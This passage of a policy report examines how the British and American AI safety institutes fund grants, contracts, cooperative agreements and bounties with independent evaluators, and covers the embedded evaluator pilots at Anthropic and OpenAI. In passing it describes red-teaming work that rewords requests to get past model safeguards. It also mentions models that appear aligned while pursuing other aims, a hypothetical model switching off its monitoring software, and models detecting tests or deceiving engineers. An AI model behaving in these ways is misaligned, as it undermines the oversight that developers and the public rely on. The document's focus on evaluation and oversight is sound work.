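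CAISI's published remit does not include a comparable grant programme. The closest American example is NIST's single $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon for the joint centre. CAISI could hardly afford anything like the Alignment Project, whose £27 million (about $36 million) is more than three times CAISI's basic annual allocation. Other American agencies fund AI research, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch. But teams funded by another agency work on that agency's questions, so CAISI has less chance to direct outside researchers towards the gaps it notices in its own tests.

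### Developers' money in the pool

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and if all of these count towards the total, the two companies together provided about 39%. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, but the official announcements give no sums for them, so industry's share may be higher.

This matters because AISI tests models from some of the same companies. OpenAI's money funds outside researchers, not AISI's tests, but AISI would find it awkward to lose a large contributor to its flagship programme after publishing a harsh report. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to criticise a backer. A company can also influence a field without interfering in any single decision, by funding research that would improve its products and leaving others to fund research that might delay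 them.

AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the final panel excludes the sponsors who helped with the proposals. OpenAI says its grant does not influence selection and only increases the number of vetted projects the pool can support. The dates are consistent with this. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution, and the ELLIS Institute announced its award ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

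The published rules still leave room for funders to influence the research. OpenAI's assurance about selection covers only OpenAI, while the rules let any funder apply its own scoring. UK AISI says that any restrictions on publication will depend on the project and its funding source, and that applicants should clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results. Most academic grants probably come with no such limits. But nothing in the guidance would stop a developer from asking for a say over the publication of research it had paid for. Researchers who may find a weakness in a funder's model most need to know about such terms in advance.

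The advisory board also raises a question about conflicts of interest. Its members include Zico Kolter, who according to Transformer sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero won one of the 60 grants. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing winners, and there is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. It is also hard to assemble a board of leading experts who have no ties to any likely applicant. Still, AISI could have disclosed the connection and how it dealt with it in a single sentence, but its announcement features LawZero's project without mentioning either.

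AISI could easily fix most of this by publishing which funder paid for which project and refusing money that comes with a veto over publication. The pool is probably already better protected than a fund that developers run through their own industry body, because a government institute organises the review and many other funders contribute. It is less well protected than a fund with no money from developers, but such a fund would have been at least £5.6 million smaller.

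### Should AISI fund research at all?

The main argument against AISI awarding grants is that its researchers could spend the time they give to outside proposals on testing instead. Other British bodies can award research grants, including UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), but none has AISI's access to unreleased models.

The grants probably take up only a modest number of staff hours, however. Suppose AISI's staff spent 15 minutes on each of 800 first-stage applications, five hours with each of the 101 shortlisted teams, and an hour a month on each of the 60 winners. That would take about 1,400 hours in the first year, or a little less than one full-time job. The real figure could easily be double that once administration is included, but it would still be a small share of the technical staff's time. In return, AISI gets 60 teams working on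 its questions, with part of the funding coming from others.

Relying on a few specialists is a bigger problem, because they can leave. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that researchers from AISI's alignment team had, with others, co-founded Sequent (now Resolution), a nonprofit to work on alignment for superintelligent systems. Teams that won two-year grants in early 2026 may therefore lose some of the people whose advice came with the money.

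Resolution also shows how much funding for alignment research has changed. When the Alignment Project began, its £15 million was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, although ARIA had a £59 million programme. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single award more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and a small part of the rest is for grants to outside researchers. A good alignment team now has more possible funders than it did in 2025.

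AISI therefore has the strongest case for funding research where its testing gives it knowledge that a philanthropist or a general research council lacks. Its staff know which tests have become too easy for models, which results they do not trust and which measurements they cannot yet make. That is a good reason to make more grants like the ELLIS Institute's, and to pay evaluators to build tests that AISI has no time to build itself.

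AISI expects to offer further academic grants, which would give it a chance to shift the balance. In February 2026 it promised to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, but it has since said, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

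## How do the institutes work with independent evaluators?

AISI pays outside specialists to build tests, mostly through ordinary government contracts. CAISI has less money and seems to rely more on agreements in which neither side pays the other. Many evaluators also deal directly with developers. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies, and no institute is known to have negotiated the terms.

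### What the evaluators offer

METR, an American nonprofit, measures how much AI agents can do without human help and reviews developers' own assessments of risk. It publishes its findings and does not charge the developers. Transluce, also a nonprofit, investigates problems such as deception and manipulation by models. It also builds tools for other researchers, including Docent, which analyses records of AI agents' actions.

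Apollo Research looks for models that mislead their developers. Its *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) describes Apollo's focus as models that "appear aligned but are not", which might behave well in a test and pursue other aims afterwards. Apollo now also offers a monitoring product, Watcher.

Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, sells security testing and advice. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people win money for breaking through models' safeguards. Faculty is a British AI consultancy that does many kinds of work for government, including testing models.

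Developers use independent evaluators to check their own results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested GPT-5 for scheming, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work. OpenAI lets these teams use their own methods, so two evaluators can legitimately reach different conclusions about the same model.

### From partners to suppliers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023. When the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the ministry employed one frontier AI specialist, who had three years' experience. The Taskforce had to rely on outside experts while it recruited its own.

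The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its first partnerships on 7 September. ARC Evals, which later became METR, would help assess future risks before the Bletchley summit in November. It had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study how frontier models might affect hacking. Two founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project would join the Taskforce on secondment to design tests of social harms.

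Seven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 partners, including Faculty, RAND and Apollo. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Apollo had published advice on the Taskforce's next steps. These early partnerships gave small, new organisations government endorsement. The announcements do not say who was paid.

Procurement notices give a better idea of the sums involved. *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), an October notice on the government website Find a Tender, records a £487,325 contract between the ministry and Faculty for the Taskforce. The stated reason for choosing Faculty was "a unique capability". Contracts Finder (2024), another official site, lists a contract worth more than twice as much for three months' work from January 2024. Faculty was to work on jailbreaks, biological data, spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) and models that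 handle both images and text.

| Supplier | Period or date of notice | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | October 2023 (notice) | £487,325 | Safety research for the Taskforce |
| Faculty | January to April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Jailbreaks, biological data, spear-phishing and other subjects |
| Pattern Labs | February to April 2024 | £293,151 | Cyber evaluation, safeguards and advice |
| Pattern Labs | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,000 | Evaluations of misuse |
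| Pattern Labs | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,875 | Attacks on safeguards |
| Faculty | November 2024 to March 2025 | £298,630 | Mapping ways to attack closed models |
| Rethink Priorities UK | July 2025 (notice) | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy |
| RAND Europe | Undated | £348,959 | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure |

These contracts total about £8.4 million, although the list is probably incomplete. Two of the Pattern Labs contracts have the same dates and almost the same value. Their tasks differ, so they are probably separate, but one notice might partly duplicate the other.

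The largest contract accounts for nearly 60% of the total. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) announced the contract, and Stotles' procurement database entry of the same title lists Rethink Priorities UK as the supplier. That organisation is better known for research on animal welfare and charitable priorities than for testing software, so it may be coordinating other specialists.

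AISI awarded several of the early contracts without competition, including the first Pattern Labs contract. It later raised that contract's value by half, from £195,434 (Find Tender, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*) to £293,151 (amended notice, Contracts Finder, 2024). A new institute that needed to move quickly had good reason to skip a long tender. But if Faculty really had a unique capability, AISI could not easily have replaced it, so Faculty's contract may have worked more like orchestration than delegation.

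AISI also tried to reach evaluators it did not already know. In October 2024 it signed a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run. The £2.3 million presumably includes the money for the evaluators, since five months of administration alone would hardly cost that much.

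### One contract in detail

In September 2024 AISI hired Pattern Labs to find ways past models' safeguards and to work on protections against such attacks. BidStats' *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards*, a copy of the contract notice, lists the value as £459,875. Over the nine-month contract, AISI paid an average of about £51,000 a month, perhaps enough for three or four specialists.

AISI specified the kind of work it wanted but left many of the details until later. In its notice on Contracts Finder (2024), it asked for datasets of tasks that a model should refuse, such as writing malicious code or creating media that incites violence. Pattern Labs had to provide a research team, agree on precise requirements with AISI's safeguards researchers at the start, and deliver a steady flow of results.

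According to the trade news site PublicTechnology, Pattern Labs would next write a plan explaining how it would look for attacks and keep supplying attacks, protections and experiments. For the following five months, with a possible three-month extension, it would send reports, code and data to AISI. An AISI researcher would meet the team every week to hear about progress and give feedback.

Suppose the team wrote 200 requests that a model should refuse, and found that rewording them in a certain way produced harmful answers to 60. It might then add a filter and try the same rewording. If the number of harmful answers fell to 15, AISI would have learned something about both the attack and the filter, and could run the 200 requests on the next model. The weekly meetings would let AISI redirect the team if, say, a developer had already fixed that weakness.

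The results went to AISI, which published a redacted copy of the contract. British government contracts of this kind normally give the buyer ownership of new work and require the buyer's approval before the supplier publicises anything. A team with an Alignment Project grant, by contrast, owns what it invents. A contract therefore suits AISI when it wants a private set of attacks, but it does much less for the evaluator's public reputation.

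Pattern Labs was also working with OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named it as an outside tester alongside METR, Apollo and both institutes, and said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, while the AISI contract was still running. There is no sign that Pattern Labs acted improperly, and a firm that tests new models for a developer probably gives a government better advice. But AISI needs to know who else pays its suppliers, particularly when it asks them how well a developer's safeguards work.

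### The American arrangements

NIST launched its AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST. US law lets a federal laboratory use such an agreement to share staff, equipment and data with a partner, but not to give it money. Evaluators therefore pay for their own staff time in return for a chance to influence NIST's guidance.

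The consortium set up working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. A large company can easily spare someone for these groups, but a ten-person nonprofit might have to take an engineer off a test. Developers may therefore have more influence over the resulting guidance than the evaluators who would use it to judge their models.

CAISI's agreements with METR, RAND and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, are closer to practical testing. They can give CAISI the evaluators' private benchmarks and data. In return, the evaluators may have their methods used by the government, but they are not known to get unreleased models.

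Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, has gone furthest in working with an institute. It announced in February 2025 that it would write tests with the American institute and run them for developers that volunteered. Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale. The partnership continued and produced the DualChem chemistry benchmark. Meta's competitors have reason to hesitate before showing Scale an unreleased model, although Scale may well have kept its testing separate from Meta.

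### Money, permission and reputation

Evaluators need income, access to models and a reputation for independence, and it is hard to protect all three at once. Suppose a nonprofit gets half its funding from an AISI contract and half from donors. A week before a model's launch, the nonprofit finds that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. If the nonprofit publishes the finding, the developer may refuse to let it test the next model, and AISI may then see less point in hiring it. If the nonprofit keeps quiet and the problem becomes public later, donors and other developers will stop trusting its reports.

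METR's record illustrates how much a developer's permission matters. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models or groups of models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could evaluate without permission because their weights were published.

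METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. It relies on donations, and refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Transluce is also taking no payment for its current work with OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and office space. Free computing still benefits an evaluator, but it creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee because the evaluator uses it for the test and cannot use it for salaries.

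Commercial evaluators need paying customers, and developers are among the most obvious ones. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, so a fee does not make an assessment worthless. If the developer paid a fixed fee in advance, the evaluator would not fear losing money on the current job, but it might still soften its report to win the next one. Refusing fees avoids that problem, but only groups with generous donors can afford to. If every evaluator followed METR's policy of refusing fees, there would probably be far fewer evaluators.

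Personal ties can also affect independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

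The point about authority is hard to dispute. The ties matter too, but they have not stopped METR from reporting problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced publicly. But Anthropic had good reason to welcome such findings, so a METR report saying that Anthropic should stop using a model would be a better test of whether the ties influence what METR reports.

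### Developers let evaluators in

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was studying whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

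In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company says evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*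 (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these narrower agreements with the "employee level" access Altman had promised. *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that all four can publish independently, but that OpenAI may remove confidential information. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can read the full reports.

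| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Team or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models undermine safeguards and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | METR can publish, with possible redactions |
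| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will start the pilot in early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, some of OpenAI's unpublished tests and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any requests for more access.

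Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI's engineers, it could tell the board committee but not the public. This is a serious gap because a company may use a powerful model internally long before selling it.

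Apollo has negotiated useful protections with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal. Transluce will likewise report which of its requests OpenAI turned down.

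These rights are useful even if OpenAI redacts heavily. A reader who learns that Apollo asked for 20 records and received 12 can treat the report with more caution. The institutes' agreements with developers are not public, so outsiders cannot judge a government test in the same way.

Other terms will affect when the public learns of a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for such disclosure periods, "cool off periods" and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's tests miss deception, because publishing it would not help a criminal much and the company might take months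 to correct the problem.

Goodfire's role is different enough that "independent assessor" may be the wrong description. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work may make models safer, but it deserves less weight as outside scrutiny.

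### What an institute still adds

A developer that invites evaluators chooses them, decides what they may see and can ask them to leave. The British institute faces some of the same limits, but it is part of the government, so a developer cannot replace it with a friendlier equivalent. Its staff answer to ministers and Parliament, and its budget does not depend on donors or customers in the AI industry.

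An institute could use its own agreements to help evaluators by asking each developer to offer outside testers the same basic terms, including a right to say what access they lacked. Evaluators have begun writing such terms. Transluce, for example, will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If AISI followed the same standard in its own reports, developers would find it harder to call the terms unreasonable. Neither institute is known to have tried this, and a developer could still refuse.

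An institute can also pay for tests that developers and donors neglect. For example, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, AISI's contract with RAND Europe pays for ways to identify and monitor the risks of using advanced AI in critical infrastructure, so that government departments and regulators can prepare. A developer has little reason to fund a study of every power station and water company that might use its model.

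The British government has a broader plan to build a market for *AI assurance*, which means checking AI systems and giving others reason to trust the results. Its 2025 roadmap includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new technologies, and proposes that experts develop a code of ethics and a skills framework before the government considers certifying individual assessors. The fund is only about twice the size of AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities, but covers a much wider field. An assurance firm might check whether a bank's lending software treats applicants fairly, which takes different skills from testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

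The hoped-for market is far bigger than the fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British industry supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They cite the roadmap's estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If both sums measure the same thing, the industry would have to grow by about 65% a year from 2024. That seems very optimistic without a law or large customers that require independent checks.

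Cavanaugh and Camilleri want government purchasing to create some of that demand, especially in critical infrastructure, where the government may want British firms to do the testing. They acknowledge that helping to set the requirements would take AISI beyond its current remit and need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Such customers could make evaluators less dependent on developers. Suppose a water company wanted to let an AI agent adjust its pumps, and AISI's requirements called for an independent test first. The water company would pay the evaluator, would want to hear about any faults, and could refuse to buy the agent if the developer withheld the necessary access. The evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test a model before release, but it would have other income if it lost that permission.

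## When does a grant, a contract, a cooperative agreement or a bounty fit best?

An institute that wants a new test for AI models can hire a firm to write it (a contract), fund researchers who might invent it (a grant), fund researchers and work with them (a cooperative agreement), or promise to pay anyone who submits a good one (a bounty). The choice affects who decides what the test measures, who owns it, and who loses money if it turns out to be useless. American law partly determines CAISI's choice, while AISI has somewhat more freedom.

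### The American categories

*Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a chapter of the United States Code, sets out which form federal agencies must use. An agency must use a *procurement contract* when its main purpose is to get goods or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a *grant agreement* when its main purpose is to give money or something else of value for a public purpose authorised by law, and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. A *cooperative agreement* has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved.

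Suppose CAISI wants 50 hacking tasks that no developer has seen, for its own staff to run. It needs a contract, because it is buying something to use. If it wants a university to study why models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a grant fits, because CAISI is supporting research for everyone's benefit. If CAISI's staff would design the experiments with the university and run some of them, a cooperative agreement fits. The chapter does not define the "substantial involvement" that a cooperative agreement requires, but reading a quarterly report presumably does not qualify.

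An agency may decide in a particular case that a contract is appropriate even though it is not mainly buying something, but it may not label a purchase a grant. It can use different forms for different parts of a jointly financed project, such as a grant for the basic research and a contract for the test that comes out of it.

The chapter gives no agency the power to award grants, so that power has to come from another law. CAISI has no statute of its own, so it relies on the powers of its parent agency, NIST, which can use all three forms. NIST's $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon for a joint centre seems closest to a cooperative agreement, since both sides were to take part in the research.

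Members of NIST's AI consortium sign a cooperative research agreement, which is easily confused with a cooperative agreement, but NIST cannot use it to pay a partner. Under the United States Code, a partner can pay a federal laboratory such as NIST, so a developer could help fund CAISI's research on its models. The confidentiality rules are more useful to evaluators. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the laboratory must not disclose a partner's trade secrets, and protection can last up to five years.

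American agencies sometimes also use "other transactions", agreements outside the usual categories that are free of many procurement rules. They suit companies that would not normally work for the government. Congress grants the power to use them agency by agency. The Commerce Department has this power for semiconductor programmes, but it is unclear whether CAISI could use it for AI tests.

### The British rules

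Britain has no separate legal category for cooperative agreements, so AISI mainly has to distinguish buying work from supporting it. The Procurement Act 2023 defines a public contract as one to supply a public body with goods, services or works in return for payment or something else of financial value. Above certain values, the public body must normally hold a competition and choose the most advantageous bid, which need not be the cheapest. The Act took effect in February 2025, so most of the AISI contracts described earlier came under older regulations with similar principles.

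Several exceptions matter for AI testing. A public body can skip the competition if, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the job and there is no reasonable alternative. It must usually publish a transparency notice first, as DSIT did in *International Resource* (2025) when AISI needed an organisation to recruit and pay the writers of an international report on AI safety. Research services intended for the public's benefit and contracts that a public body exempts in the interests of national security can fall outside the Act.

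With a grant, the department pays for an activity it wants to happen and gets no goods or services in return. Government standards call for competition by default, a written agreement on what the money may cover, and checks on how the recipient spends it. DSIT (2025) advertised the Challenge Fund, one of AISI's grant programmes, on the government's contracts website, but listed the procedure as "GRANT" and the contract type as "Not applicable".

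A grant also counts as a subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022 if it gives particular enterprises an economic advantage and could affect competition, investment or trade. This is usually a minor concern for a university studying how to measure deception. It may matter more for a company that would use the grant to build a commercial testing product, because AISI would have to check that the public benefit justified the company's advantage over its competitors.

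US agencies could probably offer a bounty under their general power to award prizes. In Britain, a bounty that leaves AISI owning or licensing the winning test is close to a series of small purchases. Neither country's law treats a bounty as a separate kind of agreement.

### How the forms compare

The table describes typical arrangements. The terms of a particular agreement can differ, especially on ownership.

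| | Contract | Grant | Cooperative agreement | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | The institute | The researchers, within the institute's themes | Both | The institute sets the rules and entrants choose their ideas |
| Who directs the work | The supplier, to the institute's specification | The researchers | Both | The entrant |
| Who owns the results | Usually the institute in Britain; American suppliers often keep their inventions | Usually the researchers | Usually the researchers, with some sharing | Depends on the rules |
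| Speed | Weeks without a competition, months with one | Months to start, often a year or more to finish | Similar to a grant | A few months for small tasks |
| Payment for failure | Little if payment depends on delivery, more if the institute pays for time | Yes, for work done properly | Yes, for work done properly | None, or a small sum for costs |
| Fitness for secret work | Good | Poor | Fair, if the partner accepts restrictions | Poor |
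| Risk to the evaluator's independence | High if the institute is a major customer | Moderate, because the evaluator may want another grant | Moderate to high, because officials help to produce the findings | Low |

Agreements often combine features of several of these types. Alignment Project grants include a monthly call with an AISI specialist, which might count as substantial involvement in the United States and make them cooperative agreements. AISI pays for results only in a loose sense, since it pays a team that meets its milestones even if the idea fails.

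The timing of payment can matter as much as the type of agreement. AISI changed the Challenge Fund so that teams could claim their money monthly in arrears, as in the Alignment Project. Previously, teams had to wait until the project ended, which few small nonprofits could afford. The fund's timetable allows up to four weeks for shortlisting, usually two for improving the proposal and up to four for a decision, so a team could have an answer within about ten weeks. It could then start within four weeks of signing the agreement.

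### Secret tests and open questions

A test loses much of its value if a model was trained on the questions, because the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. AISI therefore needs to control who reads the tasks, where they are stored and what is published. A contract can let AISI own the test, name the people allowed to work on it, require secure computers and forbid the supplier to reuse the tasks for another customer. AISI can also keep the specification private, which helps when it would reveal the government's concerns.

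Universities are a poor fit for work that cannot be published. A doctoral student who spends two years on a test and cannot publish anything about it has little to show future employers. The grant would also lose its main public benefit, which is that other researchers can check the work and build on it.

Grants suit open questions better. The ELLIS Institute's researchers, for example, have an Alignment Project grant to study whether models can detect that someone is testing them. A contract requiring them to find a reliable way to prevent this would make little sense, because no one knows whether one exists. A careful firm would refuse the job or charge heavily for the risk, while a less careful one might meet the contract's terms with a method that worked on three current models but was useless to AISI a year later. A grant pays for a serious attempt, and a well-documented failure can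 save the next team from repeating it.

A project can start with a grant and continue under a contract. A university team might use a grant to develop and publish a general method for measuring a model's hacking skill. AISI could then hire a security firm to write secret tasks using that method. Other researchers could examine the method, but developers would not see the tasks.

### How contracts go wrong

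The most common failure is to pay for work without clearly specifying it. The public Find a Tender notice for AISI's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK refers to "high quality research and evaluations" but doesn't give the number or type of tests. The full specification may be more precise. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* gives more detail publicly, listing deliverables such as help calibrating the software that marks models' answers.

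A good specification for cyber tests might ask for 40 tasks, each of which a human expert has solved and the best current model solves less than one time in five. Even then, a supplier could submit one good task and 39 minor variations on it. AISI would need to ask for variety too, or pay in stages and check the first few tasks before ordering the rest. The weekly meetings in its Pattern Labs contract were another way to catch such problems early.

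Relying on a single supplier is harder to fix. According to DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), the department gave Rethink Priorities £155,012 in February 2024 to create test tasks, and did not invite other bids. The stated justification is that only this organisation could do the work, "owing to technical reasons", which the notice does not explain. The notice lists price as the award criterion, although there were no competing bids to compare.

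Less than 17 months later, 18 suppliers, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms, bid for the £5 million contract to provide research and evaluations. Rethink Priorities' British organisation won. AISI gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. The two jobs were different and the field had grown quickly, so the 2024 claim may have been true at the time, but it would have been a bad reason to skip a competition in 2025. An institute that says only one supplier can do a job should check again before each new contract, particularly since the first contract gives that supplier experience its rivals lack.

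### AISI's bounty for new evaluations

In late 2024 AISI offered to pay outsiders for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license *agent scaffolds*, software that gives a model tools, prompts and ways to recover from errors. Testers need good scaffolds to avoid underestimating a model, because a capable model with a poor scaffold may fail tasks it could complete with a better one.

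Entrants first submitted only a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. AISI promised feedback by 19 January 2025, and £2,000 for computing costs to anyone it invited to build an evaluation. Those invited then had until 15 March at the latest, with staff commenting as they worked. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. A task would therefore take roughly 30 to 75 hours, if the lower rate goes with the lower payment and the higher rate with the higher one.

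An entrant could therefore work for several weeks and get only the £2,000. AISI reduced this risk by approving designs first and offering to tell entrants early how likely they were to win. It would also introduce entrants interested in similar ideas to each other, which could help a security expert who could not program an evaluation alone.

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets out what a finished evaluation needed before AISI would accept it. The entrant had to build it in AISI's Inspect software, make the scoring fully automatic, and show that a person or a frontier model could complete at least one example. The entrant also had to run it on a frontier model and check the logs for faults that might make the model look worse than it was. Black and colleagues recommended, but did not require, that the test be hard enough to remain useful for 12 to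 24 months. After accepting an evaluation, AISI would move it to a private collection and maintain it.

AISI extended the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than it expected. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised a one-day event in London, with its own £3,400 in prizes, where small teams could produce an entry in an afternoon. Staff from AISI and Apollo Research gave workshops in the morning, and people without a technical background could take part.

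The bounty also reached people AISI would have struggled to find through a tender. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) is a blog post by someone who discovered the bounty two days before a deadline and had little experience with Inspect. The author considered testing whether a model could be tricked into running harmful database commands, then found that companies already sold similar tests. The author was also unsure how large an evaluation had to be, and at first did not realise that the initial stage required only a design. A beginner's confusion is weak evidence that the rules were unclear, but it shows that an open invitation can create a lot of reviewing and explaining.

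AISI does not appear to have published the bounty's outcome, including how many entries it received, how many evaluations it accepted, how much it paid in total, or whether it used any of the evaluations on an unreleased model. The £2.3 million contract for administering an evaluation fund, mentioned earlier, may indicate the intended scale. Contracts Finder lists the supplier as Smarter Society and the dates as 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, which closely match the bounty's. If the contract did cover the bounty and all the money went on prizes, it could have paid for between 153 and 766 tasks at AISI's standard rates. Administration and other work would have reduced that number.

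### Easy tasks, floods and leaks

People who compete for a fixed reward tend to look for the least work that will earn it. In AI evaluations, that often means submitting an easy task that current models already solve, from which testers learn nothing about the next model. METR addressed this in its bounty by paying $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a two-hour task would earn $600 and a 20-hour task $6,000. METR's *Bounty*, an early announcement, asked for tasks longer than two hours, ideally including some longer than 20.

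AISI's formula rewarded the time spent building a task and left the judges to assess difficulty. METR's formula gave entrants a direct reason to make tasks hard, although it could also attract long, dull tasks that test patience more than skill. METR had paid more than $100,000 by the time it stopped taking new entries in November 2024. At its standard rate, that sum covers about 330 hours of professional work, or perhaps 40 day-long tasks.

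AI has since made it much easier to produce a plausible entry. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that a long-running bounty scheme for finding flaws in open-source software paused its rewards in 2026 because people were finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in a similar scheme. An institute that repeated AISI's bounty today could expect far more entries than in 2024, many of them polished but useless, and its own specialists would have to separate those from the useful ones.

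AISI might do better to pay bounties for results that are quicker to check. In a study of AI safety bounties, Rethink Priorities favoured a design in which a government or independent body defines unacceptable behaviour and the public tries to produce it in models that anyone can use. A reviewer can often confirm such a result by repeating the prompt, whereas judging a new evaluation may take days. But the results cover only public models, so this design would not give AISI new tests for unreleased ones.

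Leaked test questions are a problem for every form of funding. METR told entrants to keep their files private and to avoid AI assistants whose makers might train on their work. Avoiding those assistants is a much bigger sacrifice for a programmer now than it was in 2024. AISI had entrants work in a private copy of its template and include a canary string, a unique run of characters that a developer can search for in its training data. The string does not prevent a leak, and it helps to detect one only if developers look for it. AISI also required entrants to run a draft on a commercial model, which sends the questions to a developer's computers.

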